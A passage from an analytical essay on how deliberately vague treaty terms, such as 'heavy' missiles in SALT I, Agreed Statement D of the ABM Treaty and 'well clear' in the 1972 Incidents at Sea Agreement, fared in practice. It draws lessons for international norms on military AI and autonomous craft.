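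Depp broadly supports the Declaration but writes that "talking only to those who already agree does little to change behavior". To constrain anyone, the norm must persuade governments that would otherwise have acted differently. Some states that are not US treaty allies, including Libya and Singapore, have endorsed the Declaration, but nobody has shown that their armed forces would have used AI less carefully without it.

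### Whether vagueness brings rivals in

Vague, nonbinding wording does not seem to be enough to attract rivals. China and Russia stayed out of the Declaration even though its commitments were very easy to meet. The United States later declined to endorse the Pathways text, despite its escape clauses.

The record still offers some support for the idea. China endorsed the Call to Action, the least demanding of the texts, but declined the Blueprint, which contained a specific sentence on nuclear weapons. The Declaration had no public endorsers besides the United States until its drafters removed a similar passage, and it later had more than 50, though active American diplomacy may have contributed as much as the deletion. But removing the nuclear wording did not bring China back in 2026, when it declined the Pathways text. This is an imperfect test, because that text was more concrete on other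 subjects.

Vagueness can also give a government a reason to refuse support. Jin listed it among China's objections, and Russia complained of unclear key terms when it voted against the 2024 UN resolution. These complaints may be pretexts, but they show that undefined terms can worry a state that suspects its rivals will define them.

Control over the drafting probably matters at least as much. The UN text on autonomous weapons is far more detailed than the Declaration, yet the United States, China and Russia all accepted it after talks in which each could block any sentence it disliked. Russia was not included in the REAIM summits, where a government that disliked a sentence could only decline to sign.

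## The 1972 US–Soviet missile agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first limits on nuclear missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and both left important terms open. The two countries were in dispute over the meaning of "heavy" missile within three years. Ambiguity about future missile defences led to a dispute between a later president and Congress more than a decade after the signing.

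### Two agreements and their attached statements

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers for five years and limited missile submarines. Most ICBM launchers were silos, which satellites could count far more easily than the missiles inside them. According to a summary printed with the *Interim Agreement*, the United States had 1,054 land-based ICBMs, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618 in service or under construction. Each country promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance.

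The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles and had no expiry date. Its supporters reasoned that neither country would start a nuclear war if it was sure to be destroyed in return. A good defence, they argued, would weaken that certainty and give the other side a reason to build more missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise doubts about compliance with either of the 1972 agreements.

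The delegations attached several kinds of statement to both texts. For the ABM Treaty, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) lists seven agreed statements that the heads of both delegations initialled. Some are precise. One requires a country's two defended sites to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Another limits a large radar's power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres to three million. Common understandings record exchanges in which one delegation gave its interpretation and the other accepted it. The list ends with unilateral statements by the US delegation.

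The negotiators were able to write exact terms, as they did for the power of radars, so when they left a term vague, they usually had a reason.

### "Heavy" missiles and the SS-19

Article II of the Interim Agreement barred both countries from converting launchers for light or pre-1964 ICBMs into launchers for modern "heavy" ones. The Americans had in mind the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile. A larger missile can carry more or bigger warheads, and some American officials feared that the SS-9 was meant to destroy US missiles in their silos. The United States had no modern missile of that size and did not want one.

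The agreement did not define "heavy". Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, recounts that the US delegation proposed a dividing line at 70 cubic metres, but the Soviet delegation refused to set any line. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), which is critical of the agreements, quotes the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, on the Soviet argument that both sides already knew what the words meant. Koplow more convincingly attributes the refusal to the Soviet Union's wish to protect two larger missiles it was developing, the SS-18 and the SS-19. The United States knew about both.

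On the day of the signing, the US delegation therefore made a unilateral statement in which it regretted the Soviet refusal and declared that the United States would treat as heavy "any ICBM having a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then in service. The delegation added that the United States assumed the Soviet side would give this "due account". The Soviet delegation replied that it did not agree.

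The two sides did accept an indirect limit. They agreed not to increase the dimensions of silos "significantly", and a common understanding set the maximum increase at "10-15 percent". But it did not specify which dimensions could grow. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter. An increase of 15 percent therefore has very different effects:

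- in depth alone, it adds 15 percent to the volume
- in diameter alone, it adds 32 percent (1.15² = 1.32)
- in both, it adds 52 percent (1.15³ = 1.52)

Paul Nitze, one of the US negotiators, told the Senate that the limit applied to only one dimension, or possibly to a combination of the two. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) quotes this remark and a warning from the defence analyst Colin Gray. Designers could also fit a wider missile into the same silo by using compressed gas to push it out before its engines fired, and Gray thought this left no meaningful restraint on the size of "light" missiles.

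In 1974 the Soviet Union began to replace the SS-11, the largest light missile of 1972, with the SS-19. The 1978 Heritage report puts the SS-11 at 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 at about 100, roughly 45 percent more, while the 1979 report gives the increase as more than 60 percent. By either figure the SS-19's volume was "significantly greater" than the SS-11's, so it was heavy by the American definition, though still lighter than the SS-9. It also carried several warheads. US intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged the silos beyond the agreed 10 to 15 percent.

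Some members of Congress were furious because they had thought the Soviet Union accepted the American view. The Nixon administration had encouraged that impression without stating it outright. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, had called the unilateral statement a "safeguard". He had also warned in June 1972 that using legalistic readings to challenge the American numbers would threaten "the whole basis of this new relationship".

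The United States did not carry out that threat. It raised the SS-19 in the Standing Consultative Commission and eventually acknowledged that the missile broke no rule. Koplow quotes a later remark attributed to Kissinger, who doubted that the United States could hold the Soviets to an American statement they had expressly rejected. In 1978 the State Department told the Senate the same thing, and said American officials had raised the matter mainly to show how much they cared about the distinction in the next treaty, SALT II.

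### The SALT II definition

SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), supplied the missing definition. It classifies an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM in service on the day of signature. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight of its warheads, decoys and the equipment that aims and releases them. A common understanding in the treaty identifies the heaviest light ICBM as the SS-19.

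The missile that the United States had considered heavy therefore counted as light, though it was the heaviest in that category. The treaty also settled the argument about silos by letting each country increase a silo's volume by up to 32 percent, through any combination of depth and diameter. A silo's volume grows by almost exactly that much when its diameter increases by 15 percent and its depth stays the same.

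The definition let the Soviet Union keep the missile it had refused to give up in 1972 and gave the United States a clear limit on anything larger. American negotiators had learned from the episode, and in SALT II they did not rely on unilateral statements in the same way. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries largely observed it until 1986.

### Other unilateral statements

The SS-19 is the best-known case, but the delegations made several other statements in 1972 that the other side rejected or did not adopt.

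| Statement | Response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **United States:** a missile much larger than the largest light one is heavy | Rejected | The Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, and the United States accepted that it broke no rule |
| **United States:** putting ICBMs on mobile land launchers would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives | The Soviet Union opposed a ban | The Soviet Union apparently fielded none before the agreement's five years ended |
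| **Soviet Union:** it may add missile submarines if America's NATO allies do | Rejected twice | The allies apparently did not exceed the stated numbers in those five years |
| **United States:** failure to reach a fuller treaty on offensive missiles within five years could justify leaving the ABM Treaty | None published with the treaty | The deadline passed in 1977 and the United States stayed |
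| **United States:** a list of what counts as testing a weapon "in an ABM mode" | Not adopted in 1972 | The two sides reportedly agreed on a classified statement in 1978 |

The statement on mobile launchers seems to have been more successful than the one on heavy missiles. The United States had wanted to ban mobile launchers because satellites would have trouble finding and counting them. The Soviet Union replied that neither side had any, so there was nothing to freeze. The United States withdrew its proposal "in the interest of concluding the Interim Agreement" and recorded its objection instead.

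The Soviet Union did deploy the mobile SS-20, but the American statement did not cover it because it was an intermediate-range missile. The Heritage Foundation reports that the SS-20 used the first two stages of an intercontinental missile, the SS-16, and that American analysts worried that Soviet engineers could easily extend its range. There is no evidence that the American statement restrained the Soviet Union. By the late 1970s the United States was considering mobile missiles of its own, and SALT II provided for counting mobile launchers toward its limits after a temporary protocol expired. The Soviet Union put a mobile ICBM, the SS-25, into service in 1985.

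The US statement on testing "in an ABM mode" was more successful. In 1972 the US delegation listed events that it would count as such a test, including firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a long-range missile. *Weighing the Evidence* (Holmes and Weinrod, 1987) mentions reports that the two governments agreed on a classified interpretation in 1978. If so, the Soviet Union came to accept a reading that began as the US view. The subject was technical, and unlike a definition of "heavy", a shared interpretation probably did not threaten either country's most important programme.

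### Agreed Statement D and the 1985 reading

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty knew about interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but they also expected that lasers or particle beams might one day do the same work. They covered these possible future defences in Agreed Statement D.

The statement's declared purpose is to ensure that the parties fulfil the obligation not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allows. It provides that if "ABM systems based on other physical principles" are "created in the future", with parts that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, "specific limitations on such systems" would be subject to discussion in the Standing Consultative Commission and to agreement through an amendment. The statement does not mention development or testing.

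This mattered little until 23 March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on stopping nuclear missiles in flight. Many of its designs involved weapons or sensors in space, but Article V banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems.

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of such defences if they used new technology. His statement caused an uproar (Irish 1986, *SDI and the ABM Treaty*). Smith, who had led the negotiations, said this broad reading would make the treaty "a dead letter". After a heated meeting on 11 October, Reagan adopted a compromise under which the United States held that the broad reading was legally correct but would continue to follow the narrow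 one as a matter of policy.

The two readings agree on most weapons and differ on only one kind:

| Type of defence | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 technology at fixed sites on land | Testing allowed at agreed ranges, deployment only at the permitted site | Same |
| 1972 technology in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers | Development, testing and deployment banned | Same |
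| New technology at fixed sites on land | Development and testing allowed, deployment only after an amendment | Same |
| **New technology in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers** | **Development, testing and deployment banned** | **Development and testing allowed, deployment only after an amendment** |

### The evidence for the two readings

Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the narrow reading, these components are examples from 1972, and the definition covers anything that does the same job. An orbiting laser that could shoot down strategic missiles would then be an ABM system, and Article V would ban its development and testing. On the broad reading, the list is complete, so newer technology falls only under Agreed Statement D.

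The best textual argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one makes Agreed Statement D redundant. Irish, a law professor at the University of Michigan, points out that if Article II covers future technology, Article III already bans its deployment, so a separate statement was unnecessary. Holmes and Weinrod, who supported SDI, add that the drafters banned testing explicitly when they wanted to. Agreed Statement E, on interceptors with several warheads, includes the words "develop, test or deploy".

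De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, gives Agreed Statement D a more modest purpose. The treaty allows countries to develop and test new defences at fixed sites on land, and the statement sets out what must happen before they can deploy one. Irish reports that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on keeping that option for lasers, which fits this explanation. The statement's wording is also a problem for the broad reading, because it calls the future defences "ABM systems", which would be a contradiction if that term covered only 1972 technology.

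Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based much of the case for the broad reading on negotiating records that remained secret until the government released parts of them in May 1987. The records show that Soviet negotiators at first did not want to discuss future systems. The Soviets accepted the phrase "currently consisting of" only after the Americans assured them that another part of the treaty would settle limits on new technology. The Americans also dropped a draft paragraph on such technology. Sofaer concluded that the Soviet Union had never accepted a ban and that the United States could not have enforced one.

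Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, read the same records and reached the opposite conclusion. He found that the Americans had dropped the paragraph on condition that its substance appear in a separate text, which became Agreed Statement D. In September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Victor Karpov had said that Article V applied to present and future components. Two days before the signing, the US delegation's legal adviser, John Rhinelander, wrote an analysis of the treaty that included future technology in the definition of an ABM system.

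Nunn also said that the Americans had not pressed for clearer wording because they were reluctant to reveal secret research on lasers. Sofaer disputed this, pointing to the many references to lasers in the talks. De Tar concedes that the records are "not entirely clear" but thinks they favour the narrow reading. De Tar's account relies heavily on Nunn's, since only Nunn and Sofaer had published reports on the records.

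**The Senate hearings.** Holmes and Weinrod quote two statements from 1972. Secretary of State William Rogers wrote that the treaty would not permit deploying a system based on new technology, and did not mention testing. Smith told senators that "development work" on new principles was "not prohibited". But both statements are also consistent with the narrow reading, which allows development at fixed sites on land.

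The statements that distinguish fixed defences from space-based ones support the narrow reading. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty banned lasers in space-based defences, though not lasers as such. One of the two senators who voted against the treaty, James Buckley, objected that it would prevent the United States from developing a space-based laser. Supporters of the broad reading found no statement from the hearings that expressly allowed testing in space.

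Before 1985, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency applied the narrow reading in its annual reports to Congress. There is less evidence from the Soviet side, and Irish thought Soviet officials had said little in public until SDI made the matter urgent. De Tar cites a Soviet minister who in September 1972 described the ban on creating mobile ABM systems as unqualified, and a similar private remark by Karpov in 1976.

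Rhinelander made a simpler argument from Soviet self-interest. In 1972 the Soviet Union was strong in existing missile defences and the United States in new technology. It would have been odd for Moscow to accept a permanent ban on the space-based defences it could build while leaving the Americans free to test ones based on new technology that the Soviets couldn't build.

On this evidence, the narrow reading is considerably stronger, though Agreed Statement D supports a respectable textual argument for the broad reading. In 1986, before the government had released any of the negotiating records, Irish called the broad reading more plausible. Nixon and most of the senior negotiators rejected it. Nitze was the only senior negotiator who endorsed it, and the only one working for Reagan.

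Irish also proposed that when two governments had understood a text differently, neither should be bound beyond the minimum on which they agreed. This rule is fair, but it favours the side that wants more freedom, because a government could escape an inconvenient obligation by showing that its rival had once been unclear about it. The rival would gain the same freedom. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office had produced the new reading, confirmed when asked that the Soviet Union could now test exotic defences too.

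### The quarrel with Congress

The Soviet Union condemned the broad reading, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of its general staff, called it "deliberate deceit". But the dispute was most damaging in Washington, because the Senate had approved the treaty after officials explained what it meant. In March 1987, Sofaer told a hearing that the Senate consents to the treaty as made, "irrespective of the explanations" it receives. Senator Joseph Biden, who chaired the hearing, called this "absolutely staggering".

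Sofaer then argued that an official explanation limits later presidents only if officials clearly intended it and the Senate generally understood it and relied on it. Nunn saw that, to be safe, senators would have to write every important explanation into their consent as a formal condition, perhaps hundreds for a single treaty. They would also have to search the secret negotiating records for surprises.

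Congress first responded by restricting funding. The defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 allowed SDI funds only for tests on a previously published list, all of which complied with the narrow reading. Congress deliberately left both readings out of the act, which made it easier for the White House to accept. The act ended the dispute over the ambiguous wording, at least for a time.

The dispute then affected an unrelated agreement, the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Senators demanded assurances that no president would reinterpret it. In May 1988 they voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition, proposed by Biden, requiring the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of consent. The Senate then approved the treaty 93 to 5. Two weeks later Reagan wrote that such a condition could not reduce a president's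 powers, and Nunn replied that a president could not change a treaty, or any other law, by letter. In 1989 Koplow considered the issue unresolved.

The treaty did restrain SDI during this dispute, and the best evidence comes from the treaty's opponents. Holmes and Weinrod complained that the narrow reading prevented realistic tests of space-based rockets, lasers at full power and sensors that could track missiles just after launch. But the treaty restrained SDI only to a degree, partly because it did not settle what counted as a "component". The Pentagon tested what it called "subcomponents" and "adjuncts", such as an infrared telescope on a Boeing 767, and argued that Article V did not cover them.

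### The 1997 speed limits and the 2002 withdrawal

The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. By then another undefined term, "strategic", was causing trouble. The treaty limited defences against strategic missiles and banned countries from giving other weapons the ability to stop strategic missiles. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles. A fast enough interceptor might work against both kinds, and the treaty set no boundary between them.

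In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements in New York that drew a line by speed:

- **Slower interceptors**, with a top speed of no more than 3 kilometres per second, complied with the treaty if nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or further than 3,500 kilometres.
- **Faster interceptors** had to respect the same limits on targets, but keeping to them did not guarantee compliance. Each government would judge its own systems.

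The warhead of an intercontinental missile travels at about 7 kilometres per second, so the limit on target speed left a margin below that. The limit also applied to tests, which the other side could observe. The parties also banned space-based interceptors for use against shorter-range missiles, and space-based substitutes using "other physical principles". This time the ban explicitly covered development, testing and deployment.

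In the 1997 texts, negotiators used numbers to define a term that had been left open for 25 years. Even then, the parties could not agree on the faster interceptors, which were the most likely to threaten strategic missiles.

The 1997 agreements never took effect. President Bill Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to end the ABM Treaty. When Russia ratified START II, a treaty reducing nuclear warheads, in 2000, it said the treaty would take effect only if the United States approved the 1997 agreements. The unresolved question about missile defences therefore helped to block START II.

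President George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed a party to leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and Bush cited the threat of missile attack by terrorists or hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

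Bush withdrew from the treaty because he wanted to defend the whole country, which Article I plainly prohibited. Vague wording had let an earlier administration look for more freedom within the treaty, but no reading of its open terms, including Agreed Statement D and "strategic", would have allowed Bush's plan. He had to give up either the plan or the treaty.

### Whether the open terms were worth their cost

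The argument that open terms made agreement possible is convincing for heavy missiles. The Soviet Union was unlikely to sign a definition that ruled out a missile it was about to deploy. In 1972 the United States could probably have obtained only a vague rule, no rule, or a size limit above the SS-19, where SALT II eventually set it. The vague rule did not stop the SS-19, but it covered missiles that everyone considered heavy. The Soviet Union replaced its SS-9s with the larger SS-18, yet it kept the number of heavy launchers at around 300 into the late 1980s. This was a real limit, though nobody can show how many more launchers the Soviet Union would have built without it.

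The ABM Treaty's clearest achievement was to keep each country to a single small missile defence, the Soviet one around Moscow and the American one in North Dakota, which the United States shut down in 1976. The exact numbers in Article III deserve more credit for this than Agreed Statement D. Agreed Statement D helped the negotiators get past a subject that Soviet officials did not want to discuss and American officials may not have wanted to discuss in detail. That compromise lasted much longer than the one on heavy missiles, probably because neither side was close to building the weapons it covered.

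Critics of the agreements say that the open terms bred distrust and that a unilateral statement only shows the other side where disputes are likely. The Heritage Foundation argued that the gaps in SALT I were not accidental, because they matched the weapons that the Soviet Union was developing. This is largely right about the SS-19, but American negotiators knew about that missile when they signed, so the Soviet Union did not deceive them. Members of Congress had the best reason to feel misled, because the Nixon administration had presented a statement to them as a safeguard even though the Soviet Union had rejected it. The administration could have avoided much of the damage by telling Congress plainly about the rejection.

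Even precise terms did not prevent distrust. The ABM Treaty required each country to place new early-warning radars along its borders, facing outward. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and for years it denied that this violated the treaty. In 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it did, and the Soviet Union later dismantled the radar. The Soviet SS-19 missiles, however, remained deployed because the United States had no rule to cite against them.

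## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the missile agreements there. It sets rules for how the two sides' ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. It limits no weapons, and its central duty, to "remain well clear" of the other side's ships, specifies no distance. Yet both navies changed how they operated, and they kept meeting to discuss the rules through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

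### Collisions in the 1960s

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy, which had mostly stayed near its own coasts, began to challenge American ships on every ocean. According to a paper by the historian David Winkler in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, shone searchlights to blind sailors, and manoeuvred dangerously close to ships that were launching aircraft or refuelling. American crews behaved similarly, and the Soviets complained most about jets flying low over their ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called it an "extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken".

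On 10 and 11 May 1967, two Soviet destroyers collided with the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. Gerald Ford, then an opposition leader in Congress, suggested considering whether the navy should be allowed to open fire in such cases. In April 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's administration instead proposed talks. The following month, a Soviet bomber making low passes near the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard the plane.

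The Soviet Union finally accepted the offer in November 1970. One likely reason it accepted is that its fleet had grown faster than its supply of experienced captains. A Soviet officer told an American delegate that men in their early thirties commanded the new missile ships, and that their superiors worried about their judgement. Winkler also suspects that the navy wanted prestige, because it ranked low among the Soviet armed services and would become the only one with direct ties to its American counterpart.

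### What the rules require

According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the text in only two nine-day sessions. The first went well partly because the Soviet delegation agreed to postpone topics the Americans had no authority to discuss, mainly encounters between aircraft. White House memos in Sonnenfeldt's *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971) show that officials expected Moscow, in return, to withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with its concerns. The postponement therefore lasted only months, and the finished text covers aircraft.

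The agreement is binding, but the president concluded it without asking for the Senate's consent. Its main rules, as summarised by Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* and by the Federation of American Scientists, vary considerably in precision.

| Subject | Rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ships close to each other | "Remain well clear" to avoid the risk of collision | The distance |
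| Ships watching the other side | Keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship under surveillance | The distance, and how much interference "embarrasses" a ship |
| Aircraft approaching ships or aircraft | Use the greatest caution and prudence | Distance, height and speed |
| Simulated attacks | Banned | Whether a fast, low pass is one |
| Lighting up the other ship's bridge | Banned | Very little |
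| Actions that endanger shipping or aircraft | Give three to five days' notice, "as a rule" | When a navy may give less |

The agreement's clearest rules ban acts that sailors on both ships can see. Its vaguer rules left less room for interpretation than their wording suggests, because the agreement also requires captains to observe the international collision regulations, and seafarers already had a common idea of good ship handling. Chai (2003) lists this shared culture and terminology among the reasons for the agreement's success in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*. Diplomats who write "human control" into a text on military AI have no comparable body of practice to clarify the phrase.

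The agreement gave pilots less guidance than captains. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots, fast enough to cover that distance in about 0.7 seconds. Most people would not call this caution, but a Russian officer could reply that the pilot stayed in control, aimed nothing at the ship and broke no stated limit.

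### Why the agreement contains no distances

The Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances, and by October 1971 this was the main remaining disagreement. The US Navy refused because its intelligence officers needed to get close to Soviet ships, whereas Soviet agents could inspect American ships during hundreds of port visits open to the public. The United States also feared setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way.

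The Soviet side dropped its proposal for a fixed minimum distance on the understanding that the parties could return to it, and raised it again at later meetings without success. American participants later told Winkler privately that the proposal had probably been an honest attempt to solve a real problem. A number would have helped a nervous young captain. But a distance that is safe for two slow ships is far too short for a jet, and a hostile captain would know from any published limit exactly how close he could come.

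The case for fixed distances has grown stronger since 1972. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, argues in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* that modern sensors let ships and aircraft watch each other from farther away, and that radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure. American captains must also defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent", which is hard to judge when a jet is seconds away. Senior Russian figures were still asking for fixed distances in 2016 and 2017.

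### How the navies settled what the words meant

When one navy suspected a violation, it told the other's naval attaché, usually well before the next annual meeting, so that the accused side had time to investigate. The agreement provides for little verification, but crews could bring photographs, videotapes, charts and logs to support a complaint. Winkler wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 that the navies created special signals during the first year so that captains could tell each other their intentions.

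Officers ran the annual meetings and kept them out of the news. The first meeting, in 1973, led to a protocol banning simulated attacks on nonmilitary ships. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". He also said that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Winkler (2022) quotes these remarks in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. At a meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The two navies thus developed a shared sense of what was unacceptable by discussing individual cases, without amending the vague wording.

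The process nearly stopped in 1980. That April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the agreement around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the May meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand a renegotiation, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment.

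The agreement faced a harder test after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983 and the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the Soviets stopped interfering and were conciliatory at the next review.

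### The fall in incidents

Chai reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. Pedrozo gives the same two figures but says the number fell within two years of the signing. Chai's date is easier to trace because it comes from Lehman. "Serious" and "potentially dangerous" may be different categories. According to Bogart (2018) in *Book Review*, Winkler's book lists just over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. That is about seven a year, so the totals depend on what people count.

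The figures also come from the American side. McKinney (2019) criticises Winkler's history, *Incidents at Sea*, for using almost no Russian sources, which leaves open whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault.

Other changes could explain part of the fall in incidents. The Vietnam War, which had brought the fleets together, ended soon after the signing, relations improved for a few years, and young Soviet captains gained experience. Nobody has published a rate of incidents per encounter, which would distinguish the effect of better behaviour from that of fewer encounters.

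These explanations work less well for the 1980s. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that conduct stayed mostly professional even as changes in American strategy brought the fleets into more contact again and relations worsened. This, along with the practices that stopped after specific complaints, is good evidence that the agreement changed behaviour, though not that it caused the whole drop from 100 to 40.

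The Incidents at Sea Agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not resolve disagreements over coastal waters. In February 1988, Soviet warships rammed two American ships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union considered its own. The two governments settled that dispute in 1989 with a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a country's coastal waters peacefully.

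The U.S. and Russian navies were still holding consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) described it as unclear how well such mechanisms would cope.

### Similar rules between the United States and China

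The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It included annual meetings like those in the 1972 agreement but left out the signals, which Pacific navies later supplied through a separate code. In November 2014 the ministries added a memorandum on safe encounters. Its annexes define terms and set rules for ships, including a ban on simulated attacks. An annex on aircraft followed ten months later.

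The US–China rules are at least as detailed on paper as the 1972 ones, but dangerous encounters have continued. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2023 a Chinese fighter flew very close to an American B-52 bomber.

The biggest difference between the US-Soviet and US-Chinese cases is that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free access to the high seas, while the United States and China disagree about who may operate where. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States considers such surveillance lawful. After the 2001 collision, the Americans complained about unsafe flying, while the Chinese objected to the American plane's presence, a dispute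 that a rule on keeping "well clear" cannot settle.

Many of the vessels involved also fall outside a navy-to-navy agreement. When five Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS Impeccable in 2009, only one belonged to the navy. Two were civilian patrol vessels, and two were cargo ships that tried to snag the American ship's underwater sensor cable.

Winkler adds that both sides now publicise incidents, which makes it harder for an admiral to admit a pilot's mistake, and that China has repeatedly suspended military contacts, usually over Taiwan. He proposes that the two presidents conclude a new agreement on behalf of their whole governments, which might protect the meetings. But if Chinese crews have orders to be aggressive, as the American admiral Samuel Paparo believes, a new agreement would do little to change how they fly, because the 1972 rules worked on captains who were taking risks their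 superiors did not want.

### An agreement for autonomous systems

*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near another country's forces, especially at sea and in the air. Governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult through military channels, perhaps with a hotline. The US–China AI incident channel announced in 2026 might be used for such consultations. CNAS also discusses marking craft to show how autonomous they are and keeping autonomous craft out of certain areas.

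The proposal is attractive mainly because a rival can observe what a drone does without inspecting its software. This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying limits on military AI. CNAS thinks the agreement could be useful without being binding, as long as the parties write it down.

The parties could probably leave "autonomous" undefined by applying the rules to every craft without a crew. "Well clear" is harder to leave undefined, because a programmer has to turn it into a number or some other instruction. Suppose that, under their navies' different readings of the term, one drone boat keeps 500 metres away from other vessels and a rival's approaches to 200 metres to identify them. The first boat would keep retreating while the second kept following. An agreed distance would prevent this, but a rival that knew the distance could use it to herd the first boat out of an area.

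Signals would need a form that machines can recognise, and radio links would need protection. A 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities offers a precedent for protecting those links. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), the agreement requires a party that learns it is interfering with the other's command networks to act quickly to stop.

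The incentives would be weaker than in 1972. Chai points out that navies have few ships and value each one highly, and that a collision could kill sailors on both sides. A government loses much less when it loses a cheap drone, so it may be more willing to risk one. CNAS also warns that states abandon rules that put their weapons at a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow the old rules on stopping merchant ships, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

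Commanders' judgement is the hardest part of the naval model to replace. A paper from JIIA, a Japanese research institute, notes that the 1972 agreement relied on their self-control. A captain could interpret a vague rule, signal a question, back away and explain the decision later. CNAS argued in 2021 that machines could not follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". AI systems have since become much better at interpreting loose instructions, but a drone that has lost its radio link still cannot receive new orders if its commanders change their minds.

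Responsibility is also harder to assign. If a drone boat rams a ship, the cause may be an order, a badly chosen setting or a software fault, and the other side may be unable to tell which. A navy can correct faulty software across a fleet at once, which is easier than retraining every captain, but the rival has to trust that it has done so. The parties could restore some of the accountability of the 1972 agreement by naming an officer for each deployment, with authority over the craft and a duty to answer the other navy's complaints.

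## The Biological Weapons Convention

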